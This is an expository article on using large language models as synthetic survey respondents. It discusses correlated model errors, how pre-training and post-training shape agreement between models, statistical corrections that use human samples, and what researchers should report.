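Tests with correct answers can show whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This happened more often with more accurate models, and with models that shared a developer or architecture. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who used a different correction for chance and also found that models' errors became more alike as capability rose.

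The measure excludes agreement on correct answers, but it can still rise without any change in how models reason. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Every model chooses the same wrong answer on ten trick questions. On the other 90, errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. Two weak models each miss half of these 90, and two strong models each miss a tenth.

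| Expected number of questions | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 32.5 | 10.9 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 17.5 | 10.3 |
| Share of joint errors with the same answer | 54% | 94% |

The strong models' errors look far more correlated because nearly all the questions they still get wrong are the trick questions. Yet they give the same wrong answer on fewer questions than the weak models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and some questions may be harder than others, either of which could contribute to such a pattern.

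Both numbers would matter to a pollster, because fewer shared errors mean better estimates, but if nearly all the remaining errors are shared, checking one strong model against another will seldom expose them. The measure is informative only for questions with at least three options, because it is always 100 percent on yes-or-no questions.

### Whether the findings apply to synthetic respondents

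Answering for itself and answering as a described person are different tasks for a model. When asked to name a country, 66 percent of the US students in the data used by Parikh named the United States, while the models named it in two of 820 answers. A model told to answer as an American student might well say "United States", so the persona could replace the agreement that models show by default with agreement on a different answer.

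Assigning a persona could also reduce agreement, because each model has to guess whatever the persona leaves out. Studies of models' own preferences don't test those guesses. For example, two models could both prefer explaining a concept to recommending a product and still disagree about how many retired teachers support a tax increase.

Khan and colleagues came closer to a survey with personas by having five leading models answer 180 opinion questions from the viewpoint of 15 countries. On average, the gap between the models' answers and the human answers was 6.1 times the gap between different countries' human answers. A prompt optimised on some of the human data reduced the ratio to 1.9. The human figures are probably national averages, which tend to lie closer together than individual answers, so the ratios may exaggerate the models' errors. The study did not test whether stronger models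 agreed more with one another.

The scores from these studies also can't be converted into a difference between two preference distributions. A score of zero on the sentence task means no agreement beyond what length and position explain, whereas replies with different ideas can have an embedding similarity of 0.7. Models that agree on the most common answer, such as "oak", may still disagree widely about its share of answers.

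More accurate synthetic respondents would agree more with each other. But Verasight found that newer models did not improve its synthetic samples, and Cummins found that success on one task did not carry over to another. Researchers therefore can't assume that models with higher scores on general tests will simulate respondents more accurately. The models tested by Miklian and colleagues erred in the same direction on several survey questions, but that study did not compare weaker models with stronger ones.

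### What a direct test would require

A direct test would give the same survey and personas to current frontier models and to smaller and older ones. To separate the effect of size from that of release date, it would compare models of different sizes that one developer released together, and models of the same tier released in different years. It would need to include several developers, because Parikh found opposite trends in different companies' models. Open-weight models would be useful for the earlier years, since companies often withdraw old closed models.

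The survey should be recent enough that no model could have learned its results in training. Its questions should have more than two options, and researchers should collect both single choices and verbalised distributions. If newer models return the majority answer more consistently, their single choices could agree more even if their estimates of public opinion still differ just as much.

Each model would need to answer every question several times under each persona. With 12 models, 50 personas, 20 questions and 10 repeats, each elicitation method would take 120,000 calls. Setting the temperature to zero would not remove the need for repeats. When Parikh requested that setting, 47 of the 105 models gave answers as varied as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. The researchers would also have to keep the reasoning setting the same wherever possible.

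For each pair of models, they could then subtract the average of the two models' run-to-run divergences from the divergence between the two models' replies, as in the calculation for the Llama models. The 12 models would form 66 pairs, but each model appears in 11 of them, so the pairs are not independent and the margin of error has to reflect the number of models.

If divergence falls with capability only before each model's own inconsistency is subtracted, the stronger models are more consistent, but their underlying answers are no closer together. If it still falls after the subtraction, the underlying answers are converging, and comparing them with the human survey can show whether they are moving towards public opinion or a shared error.

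## How training makes models agree or differ

A base model has had only pre-training, its initial training on text. It continues whatever text a user supplies but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training usually starts with example instructions and answers (instruction tuning), then uses judgements about which of two answers is better (preference training). Comparisons of models before and after post-training show that overlapping training text, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest as the cause of convergence, can be only part of the explanation.

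### Similar text, similar associations

Models could lean the same way because their developers trained them on the same files, or because different collections of text lean the same way. To separate these explanations, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose training collections do not overlap. They sampled at least 174,000 documents from each pre-training collection and used language models to classify them. The collections had 1.66 to 2.55 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. On eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, the average correlation between the collections' positions was 0.96.

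The models' positions on those issues correlated with the positions in their training text at 0.88 on average, although the figure for Pythia (0.66) was not statistically significant. Because the collections are so alike, a model's positions would probably correlate almost as well with another model's text. The study therefore supports the idea that models learn similar associations from separate collections, but it can't show that changing a collection would change the model.

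Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested directly how the base model and the instruction data affect cognitive biases, rather than opinions. They took two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and trained each separately on each model's instruction data, three times with different random seeds. They then scored the resulting models on 32 biases, such as the tendency to anchor on an irrelevant number. Models with the same base were 11 percent closer to one another than models with different bases, while sharing instruction data made models only 4 percent closer. Both effects are small compared with the total distance between models, part of which came from the random seeds.

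Models also differ from one another before post-training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had three base models complete metaphors after an opening typical of a chatbot ("Sure! Happy to help"). The table shows each model's most common comparison and its share of 100 replies.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
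| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

All three models had the same favourite for doubt and for language, but not for the other topics. The options for those other topics are also familiar, and light, candle and lighthouse are close in meaning. A survey that offered these three as separate answers would still record three different favourites.

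### The same survey before and after post-training

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that training on human feedback shifts a model's opinions. It also found that base models matched human survey answers more closely than models trained on feedback, according to *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026). Later studies compare base and post-trained versions of the same models, which shows whether post-training makes different companies' models answer more alike.

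Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study to the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked each question ten times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and placed each model's most common answers on a liberal-to-conservative scale derived from people's answers. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged −3.06, and the post-trained models all scored around −2.75. Post-training had moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. These shifts imply that the base models were spread over about 2.4 points, so post-training brought them much closer together. On the 2024 questions, the post-trained models ranged from −1.84 to −2.66.

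A base model that supported nearly every proposal, liberal or conservative, could score near the centre of the scale without being moderate. Reversing the options would not reveal this.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training creates or greatly amplifies the partisan lean, but Ceron and colleagues found the same pattern of positions in OLMo 3 before post-training. Both findings can be right, because a correlation measures the pattern of positions across issues but not their strength. OLMo 3's instruction data contained 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with fewer than two in its pre-training text. Post-training may therefore have strengthened a lean that was already there.

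### Fewer different answers

Post-training can also narrow a model's answers without changing their average. Jang and colleagues measured this by adding the parameter changes from Qwen2.5's instruction tuning to the base model in steps, keeping the prompt and temperature the same. At every step, the model's repeated choices moved further from the distribution specified in the prompt, with the total variation distance rising from 0.20 for the base model to 0.52 at the last step.

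Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. They collected 100 free-text answers per question from each model and had another model match each answer to a survey option. They also asked the models to state a distribution over the options directly. The table shows the average total variation distance from people's answers, for the public as a whole and for six groups. Giving every option an equal share would have produced a distance of 0.271.

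| Model | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, post-trained | Verbalised, base | Verbalised, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made sampled answers less accurate in all three pairs but made verbalised distributions more accurate in two. In sampled answers, the base models made differences between groups about 70 percent as large as they are among people, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

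These errors also limit how far two models can disagree. For sampled answers, the limit for Qwen and the larger OLMo model rises from 0.54 before post-training to 0.89 after it. For verbalised distributions, it falls from 0.46 to 0.40. The study doesn't report the actual distances between models. It also prompted the base models with an interview transcript and the post-trained models with an instruction, so some of the change may come from the prompts.

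Some of the narrowing of answers in other studies is a preference for one answer label. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), the base version of Llama 2 7B had an error of 0.173. The chat version, which put too much probability on a single letter, had an error of 0.308. Further training on people's survey answers reduced these errors to 0.106 and 0.109, respectively. On a second set of questions, the chat version's error remained somewhat higher (0.148 compared with 0.121).

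### Different recipes

The amount of narrowing varies between developers. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked models each factual question ten times and counted how often all ten answers were essentially the same. This happened on 28.5 percent of questions for Qwen3 14B (up from 1.0 percent before post-training), 5.5 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0 percent for Mistral 7B. The models differ in size, so differences in training may not explain the whole gap. Davey and colleagues also found that Mistral models produced relatively varied text, and speculated that lighter post-training is the reason.

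Researchers disagree about which training stage makes answers more alike. In a series of models built on Mistral, Liu found that the share of questions with ten matching answers rose from zero in the base model to 1.5 percent after instruction tuning and 4.0 percent after preference training. Liu therefore attributes the increase to preference training. But the share was only 0.5 percent for Tülu 3, a Llama-based model that also had preference training. Fortier and colleagues found that replies from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were already very similar after instruction tuning and that later stages added little.

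Fortier and colleagues compared the meaning of replies to open-ended requests, while Liu's main measure relied on shared word pairs. Instruction tuning might determine what a model says while preference training determines how it says it, but neither study tested this.

Post-training can also change which answer is most likely. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predicted the responses of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. Their accuracy fell too, which greater certainty alone can't explain, because it would have left the most likely answer unchanged.

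The gap is small, but for instruction-tuned Qwen models it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise reports that post-training changed expressed values much more in Llama 3.1 than in Llama 2. If these trends continue, base models could become more alike as they get better at predicting people, while post-training could move models further from people and possibly from one another.

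### Safety training in the Taiwanese election study

Ku and colleagues examined safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse some requests. They compared each of the three open-weight models in their Taiwanese study with a variant from which they had removed the effects of this training. In the table, accuracy is the share of unseen answers that a model predicted exactly, and spread is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers.

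| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, variant | Spread, standard | Spread, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 45.2% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 45.4% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The standard models were more alike than the variants on both measures. Their accuracies differed by at most 4.5 points, compared with 6.8 for the variants, and their spreads by 0.18, compared with 0.45. But the standard models were further apart on the most sensitive question, whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. Gpt-oss was right 28.2 percent of the time and Gemma 12.0 percent, while their variants scored 18.6 and 18.5 percent. Safety training can therefore make two models more alike overall but less alike on a particular question. Making the variants may also have damaged other abilities, which could explain some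 of the lost accuracy.

Ordinary statistical models narrowed the answers too. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a spread of 0.72 and was right 58.3 percent of the time after training on other people's answers to the same survey. Some narrowing is normal for any method that gives its best guess for each person. If the available facts explain half the variance in a numerical answer, the standard deviation of the best guesses is √0.5, or about 0.71, times that of the real answers.

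Narrow answers alone therefore don't show that post-training caused the narrowness. A wider spread also isn't always more realistic. Qwen and gpt-oss varied more than the random forest but were less accurate, so some of their extra variation was probably error.

### Learning from another model's answers

Developers also train models on text written by other models, partly because human-written examples are expensive. Two models trained on text from the same model might pick up some of the same preferences, but no experiment seems to isolate this effect on survey answers. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that nobody can rule out other models' outputs even in the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral.

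Fortier and colleagues come closest to an experiment of this kind. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including metaphors written by Claude. When they added one example per topic that used the comparison Llama already favoured, that comparison's share rose to between 48 and 92 percent, depending on the topic. One example of an implausible comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had almost no effect, but five to seven copies did have an effect. The experiment shows that a little model-written text can greatly strengthen a preference the student model already has. It doesn't show Llama acquiring Claude's preferences, because the researchers chose which comparisons to add.

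Itzhak and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, or on Tülu 2, which also includes model-written answers. The models' biases still grouped mainly by base model, so training on shared model-written answers did not outweigh differences in pre-training.

Researchers could isolate the effect of a shared teacher model by training three copies of each of two base models. All the copies would train on the same instructions, but one copy of each base model would learn from answers written by people, another from one teacher model's answers, and the third from a second teacher model's answers. Comparing the copies would show whether a shared teacher brings the two base models closer together than human-written answers do.

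### Refusals and neutral answers

Post-training also teaches models to avoid taking sides. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they supported or opposed politicians' social media posts. After post-training, neutral answers rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent in Gemma 3 12B, from 0 to 11.4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent in Qwen2.5 14B. Although all three models became more neutral, the largest gap between any two grew from 5.1 to 10.7 percentage points.

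Neutral answers can also make a model look less consistent than it is. Across five wordings of the question, Gemma's agreement with itself was 60.8 percent before post-training and 49.5 percent after. With neutral and "not sure" answers excluded, it was 67.8 percent before and 68.2 percent after. The post-trained model was no more likely to switch sides, but it more often took a side under one wording and declined to under another.

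These models were giving their own views, and a persona may make them more likely to answer. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter, several refused to take a position. Only 33 of the 43 models took a position on at least half of the questions under every wording.

Missing answers can create disagreement between models that otherwise agree. Suppose two models would each have 60 of 100 personas support a policy and 40 oppose it. If one model refuses to answer for 20 of the supporters and the researcher discards those replies, its measured support falls to 40 out of 80, or 50 percent, while the other model's stays at 60 percent. This could especially affect Mistral-Small's results in the airport study, where most of its replies were unusable.

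### Shared errors and different rankings: a hypothesis

Similar pre-training text and different post-training could together produce models that err in the same direction but rank specific options differently. None of these studies tests all of this hypothesis. The percentages below are invented to illustrate it.

| Option | People and both base models | Model X after post-training | Model Y after post-training |
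|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 52 | 42 |
| B | 35 | 35 | 48 |
| C | 25 | 13 | 10 |

Both base models start with the same distribution. Post-training sharpens both, which the example represents by cubing each probability and rescaling. Model Y's developer also makes option B 20 percent more likely before the sharpening. Both models end up underestimating option C by 12 to 15 points, but X's most likely answer is A and Y's is B. A slight difference in training therefore produces a different ranking.

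Some of the evidence fits this account. Aldahoul and colleagues placed models on the 2022 voter scale, and all of them fell on the Democratic side, but their positions differed by issue. Among eight models examined in detail, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini was the most conservative on climate.

In the metaphor experiment, the base models already favoured different metaphors for time, hope and nostalgia. This suggests another explanation, that post-training may simply magnify differences from pre-training. The shared errors could also come from post-training, if developers aim for similar behaviour in their assistants.

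Researchers could distinguish these explanations by combining several base models with several post-training recipes, then giving the same survey and personas to every version and to the original base models. They would need to use one prompt format, reverse the order of the options and repeat each question. If the hypothesis is right, models with the same base but different recipes should rank options differently, and models with the same recipe but different bases should rank them similarly. If the rankings follow the base model instead, pre-training is the main source of the differences. Errors that the base models share would suggest that the pre-training text is the source, while errors that appear only after post-training would suggest that the recipes are.

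## What disagreement between models means for a survey estimate

Suppose three research teams want to know how many people support a new tax. They use the same personas, question and elicitation method, but each uses a different model. Each team collects 2,000 answers, and they get 42, 50 and 61 percent in favour (all invented figures). The standard error of each result is √(0.5 × 0.5/2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. Each team could therefore publish a margin of error of about 2 points, and the three ranges would not overlap.

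The standard deviation between the three results is about 9.5 points, and sampling explains almost none of it. If each team collected 200,000 answers instead, the standard error would fall to 0.11 points, but the models would still differ by about as much. More answers bring a result closer to the model's own long-run average, which may be far from public opinion. If b is the gap between that average and the true figure, the expected squared error of a result from n answers is

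b² + p(1 − p)/n,

where p is the model's long-run share of "yes" answers. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. When Verasight increased the number of synthetic respondents in its best system from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

Pooling all 6,000 answers gives an estimate of 51 percent, with an apparent standard error of 0.65 points. That calculation treats the answers as independent, but the 2,000 answers from each model share that model's error. Treating the models as three observations gives a standard error of 9.5/√3, or 5.5 points, and even this is too low if models tend to err in the same direction.

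### Averaging over models

Suppose each model's error, measured over many questions, has a variance of s², and the errors of any two models correlate at r. The average of M models then has an error variance of

s²(r + (1 − r)/M).

Averaging the answers of n models divides the unshared part of the error variance, s²(1 − r), by n but leaves the shared part, s²r, unchanged. The table shows the typical error of the average, in percentage points, when each model is typically off by 8 points.

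| Models averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.4 | 6.2 |

Comparing models also doesn't reveal the error they share, because the expected variance between their answers to one question is only s²(1 − r). At r = 0.9, models that are each off by 8 points would typically differ by only 2.5 points, and the average of five would still be off by 7.7. A researcher who sees only the 2.5-point difference cannot tell whether the models are accurate or share a large error.

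The average of 51 percent for the tax is similarly ambiguous. If the three models' errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by 5.5 points. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the same spread in the models' estimates implies that each model is typically off by 15 points and the average by about 13.

Measuring r requires questions that people have also answered. Jiang and Liu (2026) report results that allow a rough estimate in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, a working paper from the Montreal research centre GERAD. They used eight models to predict people's average answer to each question in three collections: Twin-2K-500, a survey of about 2,000 Americans; OpinionQA, a set of Pew questions; and EEDI, a set of multiple-choice maths questions for schoolchildren. Each model answered each question 50 times. The table gives errors in steps on the answer scale, so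 0.5 is half the distance between neighbouring options.

| Questions | Mean error of the eight models | Error of the best model | Error after averaging all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| OpinionQA | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| EEDI | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Averaging reduced the error by 21 to 45 percent. With these reductions, the formula gives an r of about 0.6 for Twin-2K-500, 0.5 for OpinionQA and 0.2 for EEDI. These values are approximate because the formula assumes equally accurate models and uses squared errors. EEDI is also a poor guide to surveys, since the "average answer" to a maths question is a mean of option numbers. On Twin-2K-500, GLM-4.7 alone was more accurate than the average of all eight models, but identifying it required human answers.

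Verasight combined a GPT model with a Claude model, found no improvement in accuracy, and attributes this to shared biases. That is plausible, but by the same kind of calculation, the combined error would also equal the GPT model's if the correlation between the two models' errors (r) were 0.6 and the Claude model's errors were 23 percent larger.

### How many people a model is worth

A model's error can also be expressed as the size of a human sample that would be equally accurate. For an evenly divided yes-or-no question, a random sample of n people is typically off by 50/√n points, so a model that is typically off by 8 points is as accurate as a sample of about 39 people. By the formula for averages, the average of five such models with r = 0.6 is as accurate as a sample of about 57 people, and the average of an unlimited number is as accurate as a sample of about 65.

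*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) estimates this number from real surveys. For each question, the researchers calculated a confidence interval from a model's first k answers and widened it by a fixed factor. The interval is wide and usually contains the human average when k is small, but as k grows it narrows around the model's own average and may exclude the human one. In their illustration, where the true figure is 40 percent and the model's is 60 percent, the interval excludes the true figure from about 18 answers onwards.

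They chose the largest k at which the intervals still contained the human average on nearly all questions, then divided that k by the widening factor. On 385 opinion questions from Pew, GPT-4o was worth about 58 survey respondents, the most of the eight models tested. On school maths questions, all eight models were worth around 20 or fewer.

A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly divided question. A team that collected 2,000 answers from GPT-4o and reported a margin of 2 points would overstate its precision about sixfold. The figure of 58 mainly reflects the questions on which the model did worst, because the intervals had to work on nearly all the questions. It also applies to only one model and one way of prompting, so a new prompt needs a new estimate.

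### Correcting a model with human answers

A small human survey can reveal a model's bias on a question and remove it. The usual method, prediction-powered inference, needs a random sample of people who have answered the question and a much larger file that describes the population but lacks their answers. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both groups. The corrected estimate is

average prediction for the large file + average of (human answer − prediction) in the sample.

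Suppose 500 people answer the tax question and 48 percent are in favour. The model that put support at 61 percent in the large file predicts 58 percent for these 500 people, which is 10 points too high, so its corrected estimate is 51 percent. The model that put support at 42 percent predicts 40 percent for the same people, which is 8 points too low, so its corrected estimate is 50 percent. The correction reduces the gap between the two models from 19 points to 1.

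The bias disappears because the model makes the same average error in both groups, and the formula adds that error once and subtracts it once. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) states that this requires both groups to represent the same population. The remaining uncertainty depends on how much the gap between human answer and prediction varies from person to person. If well-scaled predictions explain 10 percent of the variation in people's answers, the 500 interviews become as informative as about 556 interviews without predictions.

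The gain can also be negative when predictions are only weakly related to people's answers, because subtracting them then adds noise. Researchers can reduce this problem by multiplying every prediction by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen using the human sample. With a weight of 0, the formula gives the ordinary survey result.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested both versions of the correction in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, with 100 human answers per question. They used four models and three questions, about people's diet, their living standards compared with their parents', and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the models' estimates were off by 35 to 86 percent of the true value on average, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. Full-weight correction reduced the error to 7 to 19 percent, but the estimates were less precise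 than those from the 100 human answers alone, with an effective sample size 32 to 43 percent smaller. With a tuned weight, the error was 3 to 5 percent and the effective sample size rose by 1 to 7 percent on average. The largest gain was 14 percent, on the diet question.

The large fall in error therefore comes almost entirely from the human answers. On average, adding a model to 100 human answers helped about as much as interviewing between one and seven more people. Krsteski and colleagues also found that researchers with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them for correction rather than for training the model.

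In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) found similarly small gains on 83 questions from two large US surveys, one on social attitudes and one on health. Their large file was a census survey with more than three million records. The best language models raised the effective sample size by 2.8 percent for attitudes and 2.6 percent for health. For the 3,544 people in the attitude survey, that equals about 100 extra interviews. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys raised it by 7.5 percent for attitudes and 12.2 percent for health.

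Language models have an advantage over conventional models when a question has no earlier answers to train on. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5 mini's predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.44. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and 0.46 after training on 1,000.

### Learning a correction from other questions

Jiang and Liu used a different correction that needs no human answers to the question of interest. They trained a small program on questions that people had already answered, giving it each question's text and 50 model answers, then used it to predict the human average for other questions. GPT-4o's error fell from about 0.62 steps on each collection to 0.35 on Twin-2K-500, 0.31 on OpinionQA and 0.26 on EEDI.

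Some of this improvement did not depend on GPT-4o's answers. A version of the program that saw only the question's text had an error of 0.47 on OpinionQA and 0.38 on EEDI, so about half of the improvement on OpinionQA and two-thirds of that on EEDI required no model answers. On Twin-2K-500, the text-only version did worse than uncorrected GPT-4o. The paper's largest reduction, 71 percent, is for individual answers on EEDI, where the error fell from 0.345 to 0.101, compared with 0.105 without any model answers.

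The correction made the choice of model matter less on Twin-2K-500, where the eight models' errors ranged from 0.35 to 0.89 before correction and from 0.33 to 0.53 afterwards. Using all eight models at once, which gave 400 answers per question instead of GPT-4o's 50, lowered the corrected error to 0.27 on Twin-2K-500, left it unchanged on EEDI and raised it to 0.41 on OpinionQA. Jiang and Liu suggest that adding answers can amplify bias. But the plain average of those 400 OpinionQA answers was more accurate than any single model, so the problem seems to be how the program learned to use them.

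### What a correction leaves uncorrected

A correction for one question does not carry over to the next. A model's estimate may be 10 points too high for a question about a tax and 5 points too low for one about a housing policy. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) therefore recommends dividing human respondents between questions according to how hard each estimate is to correct. Jiang and Liu's program does transfer between questions, but they tested it on a random fifth of the same collections, which is little evidence that it would work on a new topic.

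A correction also fails if the model changes partway through. Suppose a team obtains predictions for its 500 respondents, and the provider then updates the model. If the new version gives figures for the large file that are 6 points higher than the old version would have given, the corrected estimate will be 6 points too high. The team can reuse its human answers with the new version, but it has to rerun the predictions for both the 500 respondents and the large file.

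The method also does not repair a poor human sample. If supporters of the tax are less willing to be interviewed, the correction will move the model's estimate towards the wrong figure. Wei and Zhu add that very small samples, including small subgroups within a large survey, can make the correction unstable.

Synthetic respondents can match a survey's totals and still be unrealistic as individuals. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models answer 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They measured how far real people were from the most similar synthetic respondent, using a ratio that is about 1 when the comparison group is another sample of people. On the World Values Survey, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Adjusting every question's totals to match the human ones lowered the scores to between 1.13 and 1.15. A statistical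 method that used no language model, but reproduced the human totals and the correlations between pairs of questions, scored 1.04. Correcting the totals therefore does not justify using the same synthetic respondents to study which opinions people hold together.

### When there are no human answers

Researchers who use models for hypothetical questions or future events can reply, as those in the airport study did, that no human benchmark exists. Often one could be collected, but nobody has paid for it. For example, a pollster can ask 500 people about a tax that no politician has proposed. A benchmark is impossible to collect when the people are dead or do not exist yet, or when the question is how people would actually behave in a situation that has never occurred.

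A spread across models is still informative in those cases. With estimates of 42 and 61 percent, at least one model must be off by 9.5 points or more. The spread can also show that a conclusion depends on the choice of model, as whether a majority supports the tax does here.

The true figure may lie far outside the range of the models' estimates, as it did in the survey of Silicon Valley developers. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right, though disagreement is a good sign that something is wrong.

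The best available substitute for a benchmark is a set of similar questions that people have answered. Huang, Wu and Wang designed their method to use such a set, and researchers could use the same questions to estimate s and r or to check whether models disagree more when they are more wrong. Their method's guarantee holds on average over questions like those in the set, not for any particular new one. Verasight's system did worst on a question about how much people had heard about a US military strike in Venezuela, which took place after the model was trained. Someone who had calibrated the system on familiar voting questions would have been far too confident in its answer to that one. Questions that were new to the model when people answered them would make a better test.

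For future events, the benchmark arrives eventually. A team can publish each model's forecast in advance and score it afterwards.

### What to report

Under its June 2026 code, AAPOR expects researchers to disclose the dates of data collection, the number of human responses, any instructions given to chatbots, what the AI did, and how people oversaw or validated its work. According to AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026), the ban on the words "poll" and "survey" applies only to AI-generated data, so a human survey that uses model predictions to improve its precision can presumably still be called a survey.

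The code also restricts margins of error. For samples not drawn at random, researchers may give a measure of precision only if they define it, describe the underlying model and explain how they validated its assumptions. By that standard, none of the three tax results should be reported with a margin of error of 2 points.

AAPOR's task force sets a similar minimum for disclosure, with fuller documentation for studies that others may want to reproduce. Rothschild and colleagues also warn researchers not to assume that a model's past performance will continue. For a silicon sample, the differences between models, prompts and dates make the following details necessary:

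- the exact version of each model and the date of each run;
- the elicitation method, the full prompt, the personas and the order of the options;
- the temperature and reasoning settings;
- the rules for cleaning replies, and the share of replies discarded;
- the variation between repeated runs;
- the result from every model tried, including those left out of the final average;
- any comparison with human answers, and how well a simple method without a language model does on the same task.

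Chen and colleagues recommend that last comparison, along with separate scores for totals, individuals and groups. They also advise against assuming that a larger model is safer. When they used synthetic respondents to choose which group to target, the models picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 percent of cases.

A report on the tax question could name the three models and list their estimates (42, 50 and 61 percent), the standard error within each model (1.1 points) and the standard deviation between models (9.5 points). It could also state that no human answers were available. Three models are too few to measure the standard deviation between models well. If they were a random draw from all suitable models, with normally distributed results, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from 5 to 60 points. With ten models and the same observed standard deviation, the interval would run from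 about 6.5 to 17 points.
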